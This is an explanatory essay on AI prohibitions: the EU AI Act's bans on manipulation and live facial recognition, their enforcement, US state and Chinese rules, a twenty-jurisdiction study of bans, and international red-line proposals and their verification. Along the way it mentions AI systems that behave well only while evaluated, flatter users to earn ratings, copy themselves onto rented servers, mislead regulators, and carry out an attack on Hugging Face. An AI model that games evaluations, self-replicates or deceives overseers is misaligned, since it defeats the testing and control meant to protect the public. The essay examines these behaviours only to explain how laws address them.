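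Russell denies that his rule would deprive society of the benefits of AI. He told reporters that it is "nonsense" to suppose that people who want medical diagnosis must accept AGI that nobody can control. For some products he is clearly right. A program that reads X-rays and can output only one of twenty diagnoses will never give anyone instructions for a weapon, and its developer could prove that easily. But a general chatbot can discuss the X-ray with the patient, draft a letter to the hospital and answer whatever the patient asks next. It is useful because it accepts any request, but that also prevents its developer from proving what it will do.

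A law can reasonably require proof of compliance that no developer can yet provide if a single breach could kill a great many people. Legislators who pass such a law should tell voters that it will work as a moratorium until the engineering improves, and should say which products it covers. For defamation or a bot that poses as a clerk, a measurable limit on violations would be enough.

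## How bans are written into law and enforced

The slogan "AI must not manipulate people" is too vague for a judge to tell whether it covers an unusually persuasive advertisement. The European Union's version, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, is a single clause of 94 words. Most of those words narrow the ban, and many of them give a company something to dispute.

### The ban on manipulation, element by element

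Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current clause. A regulator has to prove an act, a technique, a distorted decision and significant harm. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), all four must be present, with a plausible causal link between them.

The EU AI Act's bans apply to selling, supplying or using a system, which a sales record or a live website will usually prove. A company that builds a manipulative chatbot but only tests it in-house does not breach the Act, because research and testing before release are exempt. Someone who uses a chatbot to manipulate a partner does not breach it either, because the Act places no duties on people who use AI in their private lives. The bans still apply to software published under an open-source licence.

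The technique must be subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. The Act defines none of these terms, so the Commission gives examples: an image that flashes past too quickly to notice, background sound that makes users anxious, and a synthetic voice that imitates a relative.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and the Commission applies the ban even if no human intended the manipulation. A chatbot, for instance, may learn to flatter or frighten people because those answers earned high ratings in training. One of the Commission's examples is a system that detects an evaluation, behaves well until it ends and then returns to its old behaviour. Cheating on a safety test could therefore breach Article 5, though the regulator would still have to show that the system distorted someone's decision and was likely to cause harm.

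The Commission also does not treat incidental manipulation as prohibited if the provider took appropriate precautions. It tends to excuse a chatbot's ordinary false statements if the provider warned users, installed safeguards and did not intend the system for settings such as health or elections.

The clause on manipulation covers techniques that "appreciably" impair people's ability to make an informed choice and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Distorting behaviour can be the technique's "objective, or the effect", so a regulator does not have to prove intent. The Commission borrows a test from EU consumer law, based on how an average member of the targeted group would probably react. If a system tailors its manipulation to one person, the regulator may consider that person's likely reaction instead. A likely distortion is enough, even if none has happened yet.

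The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, but it must be significant. Suppose a shop's chatbot falsely tells a customer that only one toaster is left, and the customer buys it. The chatbot used a deceptive technique and changed a decision, but the customer lost perhaps €30, so Article 5 doesn't apply. Consumer law may still forbid the false claim. If a chatbot used the same trick to make a pensioner put all her savings into a worthless investment, the harm would clearly be significant.

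The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that steers some users into excessive exercise without rest or water. If a heart attack is a reasonably likely result and the provider took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the provider meant to improve people's health.

Requiring proof of several elements narrows a ban more than any single word does. If a regulator had an independent 70% chance of proving each element (the technique, the distortion and the harm), it would prove all three only about a third of the time.

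The Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because, it says, violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. A company with a doubtful case can cite that passage in its defence.

### When police may scan a crowd

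The ban on live facial recognition has a simpler basic rule but far longer exceptions. Article 5(1)(h) forbids the police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. It covers only use, while most of the other bans also cover sale. A company may therefore sell a live facial recognition system to a police force, even though the force would break the law by using it without authorisation.

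Police may use the technology if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

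Each of these exceptions applies only in member states that have passed a law allowing it. The police force must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance and limit its duration, its area and the people the police are looking for. The police must then notify two regulators, and nobody may make a decision that harms a person legally based on a match alone.

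Suppose a child goes missing near a railway station. Officers load her photograph into a facial recognition system, and the cameras compare it with the face of everyone who walks past, perhaps forty thousand commuters. The law limits whom the police may look for, but it can't limit whose faces the cameras scan, because the system has to examine each face to rule it out.

In an emergency, the police may start scanning without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. By then a demonstration or a football match would be over. Deletion protects the people in the crowd from later use of the data, but not from the scan itself or from the feeling that the police were watching.

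The law also brings back the balancing that a red line is supposed to end. Whoever approves a search must consider how serious the harm would be without the system, and how its use would affect the rights of everyone concerned. For the police, this is closer to a warrant requirement than to a ban, though it still stops officers from leaving the system running all day in case someone of interest walks by.

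The ban's scope depends as much on two boundaries as on the listed exceptions. The definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute before they run a search. A search of last week's recordings falls under the rules for high-risk systems instead. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so Article 5 may cover a police force's use of a camera but not an intelligence agency's use of the same one.

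### Who can fine whom

Breaching any ban in Article 5, including the one on nudification, carries a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000, which it might recover in a few weeks.

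Each member state decides whether and how far regulators may fine its public authorities. The ban on live facial recognition applies only to law enforcement, so in some countries the only bodies that can break it may face no fine. EU institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees, face fines of up to €1.5 million.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, do most of the enforcement. They can start a case themselves or act on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. If a case affects several countries, the authority must inform the Commission and the other countries' authorities, and the Commission can decide whether the practice is prohibited.

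Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has also been able to enforce the rules on prohibited practices (Article 5), according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to reduce risks. The law firm gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, but that limit applies to breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, not Article 5.

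### Enforcement so far

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but for a long time hardly anyone could enforce them. The Future of Privacy Forum dates enforcement from August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) dates it from August 2026. The dates differ because the Act's articles on penalties applied from August 2025, while the chapter that gives authorities their supervisory powers applied a year later.

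Member states were also slow. They had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that seven months later the Commission's list showed contact points for only eight of the 27. Even the AI Office still had only draft rules for its proceedings against AI systems in November 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) for better protection for outsiders who supply information.

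Enforcement so far has consisted mainly of preparation and the Commission's enquiries to app stores and platforms about nudification apps. A contested case against a large company would probably take much longer than the four months since August, so the lack of a landmark fine is weak evidence about whether the bans work. It does mean nobody knows how a court will interpret "significant harm".

The delay has also affected decisions about new bans. In May 2026, nine months late, the European Commission published the first of the yearly reviews that the Act requires. It set two conditions for a new ban: the existing list must not cover a practice that undermines EU values or rights, and other EU laws must not deal with that practice adequately. Most of the member states consulted in May 2025 saw no need to change the list, largely because they had no experience of enforcing it.

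The Commission used similar reasoning about emotion recognition in migration, which several respondents wanted to ban. It saw no immediate need for a ban because it had no empirical evidence that the rules for high-risk systems were inadequate. But those rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody could yet have collected such evidence, and campaigners can't reasonably be expected to provide it.

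### Intent in Texas, licences in Illinois

American states have drafted their bans differently. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime.

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep users talking, and the chatbot agrees with a depressed teenager that life is pointless. If he then harms himself, a European regulator could argue that the chatbot had the effect of distorting his behaviour. The Texas attorney general would have to show that the company aimed to encourage self-harm, and hardly any company does. The usual problem is that a company pursues another aim, such as longer conversations, and pays too little attention to the consequences.

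Texas also bans developing or distributing AI systems with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The developer of an app that undresses people in images could argue that it was also meant for other edits, such as changing the colour of their shirts. The law's ban on discrimination also requires intent, which unequal results alone do not prove. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and a company that corrects a violation within 60 days of a warning avoids the penalty.

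An intent requirement protects a developer whose product a stranger misuses, and it lets an honest company be fairly sure that it complies. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind before it sends someone to prison. But that principle is a weaker reason for leaving a dangerous product on sale, since withdrawing the product doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy does not require proof of intent. It forbids offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A regulator has to show only that the service was therapy and that no licensed professional conducted it, not that a patient got worse. A company can try to avoid the ban by selling much the same conversations as self-help or companionship, and the regulator then has to argue that they are really therapy.

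One clause of Nevada's law forbids a provider to represent its AI system as capable of professional mental health care. A regulator may need only an advertisement to prove a violation, but a company may be able to comply with the clause just by rewriting the advertisement.

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots bars companies from letting their chatbots talk to users without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide. An inspector can easily check whether a company has a protocol, but not whether the protocol works well. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, so enforcement doesn't depend on one official. Extra protections apply to users the company knows are minors, which gives companies a reason not to ask users their age.

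The EU has no specific ban on such chatbots. In its May 2026 report, the European Commission suggested that the most harmful ones might already breach the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. That would allow much larger fines than Illinois can impose, but a regulator would first have to prove far more.

State laws can also be repealed quickly. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law on high-risk AI with a narrower one that avoids mentioning discrimination, according to *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026). Observers saw this as a response to industry complaints and a federal threat to withhold funding.

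### China's list of forbidden content

According to Chee's summary, China's rules for generative AI ban outputs that endanger national security or spread terrorism, ethnic discrimination, pornography, violence or "fake and harmful information". Services that the authorities think could shape public opinion must register before they launch.

Violations of such a ban are very easy to prove. A regulator needs only one forbidden answer, and doesn't have to show that the company intended it, that anyone believed it or that it did any harm. Because the regulator also decides what counts as harmful, a company can't find a loophole in the wording, but it can't be sure that it complies either. It will therefore probably block a lot of lawful and useful material. Wording that might stop a dangerous medical falsehood can also stop criticism of the government.

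Taken literally, the ban would be impossible to satisfy, for the same reasons that no developer can guarantee a chatbot will never defame anyone. A 2024 Chinese technical standard sets a more achievable test. A provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the system's answers must be acceptable. The test is fairly lenient, but the ban is still absolute, and a company that passes has no defence if a particular answer angers the authorities.

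China's rules on AI companions rely less on judgement. Chee lists compulsory breaks, reminders that the companion is not a real person, age checks, time limits for minors, and a ban on intimate virtual relationships with minors. An inspector can test most of these by timing sessions and signing up with a false date of birth. The age checks also avoid the gap in California's law, though adults have to give up some privacy to prove their age.

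### 127 bans in twenty jurisdictions

The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues is the fullest comparison of such choices outside the United States and China, covering nineteen countries and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched for statutes, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI. They found relevant provisions everywhere except South Africa.

The researchers recorded how strict each of the 127 prohibitions is, whether its text names a way to detect a breach, and whether it targets a use (90), a capability (24) or an outcome (13).

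These numbers depend partly on how the researchers counted. They normally made one record for each section of a document, so a long law with many short sections adds more bans to the count than a compact one. They left out military and national security rules, court judgments and most voluntary company commitments. They counted a technology-neutral law only if its text named a harm typical of general-purpose AI and extended explicitly to AI-generated material or conduct. Their categories come partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU looks more thorough than it otherwise would.

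An AI model, Claude, proposed the coding for 471 of the study's 587 records, and a researcher checked each against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each country. The study describes the rules as written, which may differ from how people treat them. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although it has no legal force.

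Many of the 127 bans are worded as recommendations. In the EU, 28 of 29 use language such as "shall not", as do 12 of 14 in Brazil, but Australia, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates mostly write "should". The capability bans, which are closest to what the international campaign for red lines wants, are also mostly recommendations, because 19 of the 24 come from Australia, India and the Emirates.

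Only about eight of the 127 bans name an outside monitor to look for breaches, such as the police in Taiwan or a returning officer in Singapore. None gives the job to an AI safety institute, although eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI. About 56% of the bans name no means of detection at all. This is more common among absolute bans (27 of 39) than among the rest (about half). Bans that do name a means most often rely on the regulated company or body to monitor itself.

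No ban in the sample takes effect at a specified level of capability. The EU and South Korea do set thresholds for computing power, but crossing one brings extra duties and does not make a model illegal.

### Four ways to write one ban

Schwab and colleagues found four formulations of a ban on loss of control. The differences matter in practice. For example, suppose the online shop's agent rents a server and starts a second copy of itself there without asking anyone.

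| Where the rule appears | What it restricts | Does the extra copy breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles in the United Arab Emirates | AI that hurts or deceives people autonomously | No, unless the agent deceived someone to get the server |
| Assessment framework in New South Wales, Australia | Self-replication beyond set limits, and systems without a real-time kill switch | Yes, if one copy is over the limit |
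| India's AI governance guidelines | Critical actions that an AI system takes without human approval | Only if renting a server counts as critical |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | A developer's decision to go ahead when it should not | No, because the rule concerns the developer's decision |

None of the four texts is a statute. The New South Wales wording is the easiest to test, because an inspector can count copies and test the switch. The Indian wording covers more kinds of danger but depends on what "critical" means. The Emirati wording would allow an agent to spread across a thousand machines as long as it stayed honest and hurt nobody, even though it sounds the strictest.

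### Why some dangers have no ban

The bans cluster around manipulation, children's safety and human rights. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Schwab and colleagues attribute this pattern to the laws countries already had. A country that punishes possession of child abuse images can add a few words to cover synthetic ones, and its police and courts already know how to enforce the law. It has no comparable law to extend to machines that resist shutdown.

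This explanation is convincing for loss of control but less so for cyberattacks, since most countries made hacking a crime long ago. For cyberattacks, existing law seems to have been a reason not to write a new ban. One EU member state suggested extending Article 5 to AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The European Commission replied in its May 2026 report that existing EU law seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, and promised to keep monitoring it.

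That answer works when a criminal uses AI to break into a bank, but less well for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Laws against hacking generally punish a person who meant to gain access, and in that kind of case there may be no such person. Secret military and intelligence rules may fill some of the other gaps, but outsiders cannot check.

### Which qualifiers weaken a ban

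A ban can have conditions and still be effective. In these laws, the conditions that weaken a ban least are facts an inspector can check, such as whether a person consented, whether a therapist had a licence, or whether the police asked a judge within 24 hours. Companies can see what these conditions require and have little room to argue about how much good their product does.

Conditions about degree, such as "significant" harm or "appreciable" impairment, cause more trouble but are hard to avoid. Without a harm threshold, a shop could be fined €35 million for the lie about the toaster, and courts would soon look for ways to excuse the shop. Regulators can make such words more precise by publishing decisions, which is one reason the slow start to enforcement matters. Legislators could also shift the burden of proof. Once a regulator had shown that a company used a deceptive technique and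 that it distorted a decision, the company would have to show that serious harm was unlikely. The company has the records of what its chatbot told people, which the regulator usually lacks.

A "sole intent" requirement comes closest to making a ban useless, because almost any product has a second purpose or can be given one. A legislature worried about punishing honest developers could require intent for the heaviest penalties but allow orders to change or withdraw a product based on its harmful effects alone.

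An absolute ban that nobody monitors may achieve less than a conditional ban with an inspector, but legislators can add monitoring without changing the ban's wording. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws, banned some commercial uses of autonomous systems in 2023 unless the systems met certain conditions. In 2026 it added a scheme under which accredited outside bodies certify that a system meets those conditions.

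## Can rival governments agree on the same bans?

A national regulator can send an inspector to a company and fine it for refusing to cooperate. No one has that power over the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading AI models. Each government would have to agree to a shared ban voluntarily and be able to verify that the other was complying. Neither agreement nor verification depends on public outrage or fundamental rights, the usual grounds for a domestic ban.

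The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe international red lines as the "lowest common denominator" among states. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser who runs the French Center for AI Safety, argues that even rivals want to prevent the worst outcomes. He cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union supported during the Cold War.

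But a government may want its rival to obey a ban that it would secretly break itself. Suppose breaking the ban is worth *g* to a government, getting caught would cost it *L*, and the chance of getting caught is *d*. The government does better to comply if

d > g / L

If a government would gain 10 by breaking a ban and lose 40 by getting caught, because its rival would then stop complying too, the chance of detection has to be above one in four to deter cheating. The amount of inspection a ban needs therefore depends on how much a government could gain by breaking it, ranging from hardly any for something neither side wants to do to a great deal for something that could win a war.

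### Three lists and the people who wrote them

Chinese and Western scientists wrote the earliest of the three main lists, the IDAIS statement, at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. One of its five red lines forbids AI systems from consistently misleading their designers or regulators about whether they would cross the other four. Without that line, a system could break the other rules and still pass its tests.

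The *Global Call* followed in September 2025. Its signatories endorsed a short text that contains no specific prohibition. The organisers published examples separately and do not campaign for any particular one.

The third list comes from the Athens Roundtable, which met in London in December 2025. The Future Society, a non-profit, invited 76 experts from 16 countries to a closed session where nobody could be quoted by name. Its staff analysed anonymised transcripts and sorted the proposals into seven domains. They note that the specific lines "do not represent full consensus among participants".

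| Subject | Beijing statement | *Global Call* examples | Athens Roundtable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and self-improvement | Only with human approval and assistance | Only with explicit human authorisation | No models that update their own weights in real time |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No substantial help with designing them | No systems that help develop them | No information that helps malicious actors make them |
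| Cyberattacks | No ability to cause serious losses autonomously | No uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | No hidden communication between models; limited access to sensitive data |
| Loss of control | No undue power-seeking; no misleading regulators | No systems that people cannot shut down at once | No access to the model's own hardware or to large financial services |
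| Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch | – | Human control of both | Human control of both |
| Surveillance | – | No mass surveillance or social scoring | No monitoring of people for their political beliefs |
| Manipulation and children's safety | – | No superhuman persuasion of large populations; no child abuse material | Much the same, plus no encouragement of self-harm |
| Control of power, water and finance | – | – | No autonomous control |

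All three lists cover self-improvement, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and some form of loss of control. The Beijing scientists left out surveillance and autonomous weapons, two areas where governments would have to restrain themselves. They were writing about catastrophic risks and called their list non-exhaustive, so the omission doesn't prove that they disagreed about either.

The *Global Call*'s organisers report that the same six domains "surfaced independently" at each workshop, across five countries. "Independently" is too strong, because the campaign convened the workshops, The Future Society co-led the campaign and ran the Athens session, and the campaign's example on self-replication cites the scientists' consensus. People who accept an invitation to discuss red lines are also likely to favour them.

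The six domains omit two of the Athens seven, human rights and control of critical infrastructure. Participants in London had proposed a human rights line that AI should never decide criminal sentences, but they also recognised that lines based on human rights would have limited reach in a world with many non-democratic governments. The EU's bans on social scoring and crime prediction may therefore be among the hardest to turn into a global treaty, even though lawmakers have already written them.

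Agreement among invited experts is weak evidence that states will agree. A defence minister who signs a statement against autonomous weapons might have to give up a weapon, a sacrifice no scientist makes by signing. The former heads of state who signed the *Global Call* can no longer commit their countries. Still, scientists from rival countries who agree about a danger can explain it to their own governments.

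The experts in London did not expect a treaty soon. They thought any universal red line on loss of control would first require the United States and China to coordinate, which they considered difficult. They broadly agreed that governments should begin with public procurement rules, conditions on financing, and model laws that each country could adapt.

### The call that named no line

The LessWrong user habryka, commenting on *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, Segerie's page on the forum, was glad of the project overall but wrote that "none of these lines seem very red to me". The user found it confusing that a call for red lines did not propose one, and argued that everyone would like clear lines and the central question is what they should be.

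habryka also criticised a line that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had proposed to the Security Council in September 2025: AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons. Current models already lower those barriers slightly, so a literal reading would ban them all immediately.

Segerie replied that this red line was not the campaign's. He wrote that including a specific red line in the call would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". He said the exact wording had to come from a dedicated negotiation. The organisers were unsure about the wording, and Segerie thought some possible versions would have done more harm than good.

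A similar approach worked for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to protect it but did not require specific cuts in any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added those requirements two years later. A vague agreement can be a useful start if countries return to negotiate the details, although they may then discover that they had supported different things.

In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Segerie wrote that it was "time to write more clearly the red lines". The campaign's example on cyberattacks has since become more specific and now includes AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A tester would still have to decide which defenders to measure, since a bank may fix a flaw in hours and a small hospital may take months.

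### What governments have put in writing

| Date | Occasion | What governments agreed or asked for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation | No AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | None |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention opens for signature | Each party must assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban | Binding on states that ratify it |
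| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| September 2026 | Joint call by 21 countries' leaders and the European Commission | Mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible oversight body | None |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | A need for "joint guardrails", according to Trump | None |
| November 2026 | UN arms conference in Geneva | Experts will draft rules on autonomous weapons | Undecided |

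The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding text in the table, and it leaves each country to decide whether to ban anything. The UNESCO recommendation is more specific and far more widely supported, but nobody inspects compliance. China supported it, although the EU's expert group had used China as its example of citizen scoring. The United States gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

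The nuclear pledge is narrower than campaigners suggest. In Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The *Global Call* cites the pledge as a precedent for also keeping AI out of "critical command-and-control decisions". But a president who decided to launch because software wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have kept the pledge.

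Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command systems, so the pledge depends on both having little temptation to break it. Few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. The pledge was probably one of the easiest AI limits for the two governments to accept, so it is weak evidence about whether they would give up something they want.

In the wider UN debate, governments agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about what to do. At a Security Council meeting convened by France on 23 September 2026, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, argued that the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). According to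 China's state news agency, Xinhua, Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to set its own controls, while China's ambassador called for cooperation and for equal attention to development and safety.

Segerie's organisation found a similar pattern when it analysed nearly 200,000 public documents from 19 countries and international organisations. Segerie reports that about 40% of officials' statements on AI expressed concern and 20% were optimistic, and that officials in both the United States and China mentioned loss of control. Chinese officials were among those who spoke most about international cooperation, while American officials spoke about it much less. These figures measure what officials say in public, which commits them to little.

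The *Global Call*'s organisers hoped that the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, would agree on a document setting out clear and verifiable red lines. Two months later, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, welcomed the dialogue's creation but asked of AI governance, "where is the action?" Speaking to the Human Rights Council, Türk (2026, in *HRC63*) urged countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to "come together around agreed red lines", with independent verification. His appeal suggests that the July meeting had not agreed on any.

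Including the supply chain is practical because advanced chips depend on companies in only a few countries, which could refuse to supply a developer that crossed an agreed line. But Türk can only appeal to governments, and the country with the most leading AI companies opposes new global controls.

### Guardrails without a text

The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

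Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

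An unwritten agreement gives neither side anything to verify. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer switches on a system that then chooses hundreds of targets. Both governments could believe they were complying while following quite different rules. The incident channel is more useful for now, because it lets either government explain an AI system's attack before the other mistakes it for a deliberate one.

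On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The decision does not yet ban any weapon. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

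### The deadline in December 2026

The *Global Call* asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. As of 5 December they had no such agreement, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline.

The organisers hoped for something more modest than their slogan by the end of the year, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments to launch them. The September call by 21 countries and the European Commission comes closest to such a joint statement. But *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a demand for mandatory testing and possible oversight, which would help enforce a list of bans but would not provide one.

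The last major event on the Athens experts' calendar is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. The United States is the host, so a breakthrough on global rules is unlikely. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to put AI at the centre of its discussions.

Guterres has already set a later date, urging countries on 24 November to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to press for them. Also on 24 November, he told the Security Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported. In 2025 he had asked for a binding treaty on such weapons by 2026, but the experts in Geneva now have until late 2028 to finish a draft.

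Missing the deadline doesn't show that agreement is impossible. Diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the campaign gave governments 15 months. But AI companies release new models every few weeks, so a treaty that took a decade would have to cover systems that nobody could describe when the talks began.

### What inspectors could count

Campaigners often cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. They could do this because nerve agents are physical substances they can weigh, sample and watch being destroyed. Making them in quantity also takes equipment and ingredients that leave traces. Members must declare factories that handle listed chemicals above set amounts, and no member may hold more than one tonne of the most dangerous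 group, which includes sarin.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its forces had used both sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is especially hard to control because towns need it to disinfect water. The convention forbids its use as a weapon, but having a tank of it is not in itself a violation. General-purpose AI models resemble chlorine more than sarin, since the same model can teach chemistry and help a poisoner.

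The Montreal Protocol was easier to enforce because a few companies made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and they could develop substitutes. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

Above all, the banned chemicals escape into the air, where scientists can measure them without anyone's permission. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen since 2012. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

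The campaign also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, as proof that enemies can cooperate. But that treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Segerie acknowledges this problem and wants an AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that can inspect companies.

An AI agency's inspectors would have much less physical evidence to examine than their chemical or nuclear counterparts. A model's weights are a file that someone can copy to a few portable drives, and using them releases no detectable gas. Even with full access, inspectors couldn't use tests to show that a model will never cross a red line, a problem national regulators also face. Inspectors would also need access to commercial and military secrets that a rival government would want to steal.

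Large data centres are easier to find because they use enormous amounts of electricity, they need advanced chips, and satellites can photograph them. The Beijing scientists proposed that governments register training runs above a set amount of computing power. They also wanted an international audit to confirm that countries met global standards before they gained access to global markets, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) similarly argues that the development of the most advanced AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

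This could work for a limit on the size of training runs, but such a limit is only a rough substitute for the bans on the three lists. A satellite photograph doesn't show whether a data centre is training a hacking agent or answering students' questions. Any fixed limit would also become less effective over time as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

A ban on weapons advice from commercial AI products is more promising. Any government can buy access to a rival's chatbot and question it, and can download and test the many Chinese models with public weights. Neither government gains much from a public chatbot that helps terrorists, so neither has much reason to cheat. Borenstein and Peltz report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an appearance at the Security Council to ask countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to set common standards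 for testing.

Such an agreement might not need a new treaty. The chemical and biological weapons conventions already forbid members to help anyone make these weapons, and several participants in London wanted courts and treaty bodies to apply those duties to AI. In a March 2026 report, the organisation that enforces the chemical convention began listing ways to misuse AI, according to the *Global Call*. But foreign testers still couldn't examine a model that a company or army kept private.

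A ban on autonomous weapons is much harder to verify. A drone that waits for a human's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Armies also have a strong incentive to use them, because a drone that chooses its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Türk cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August 2026 and that Ukraine had tested such weapons too. The experts drafting rules in Geneva could require armies to keep tamper-proof records of who approved each strike. Investigators could then check the records after a suspected breach, if the army agreed to hand them over.
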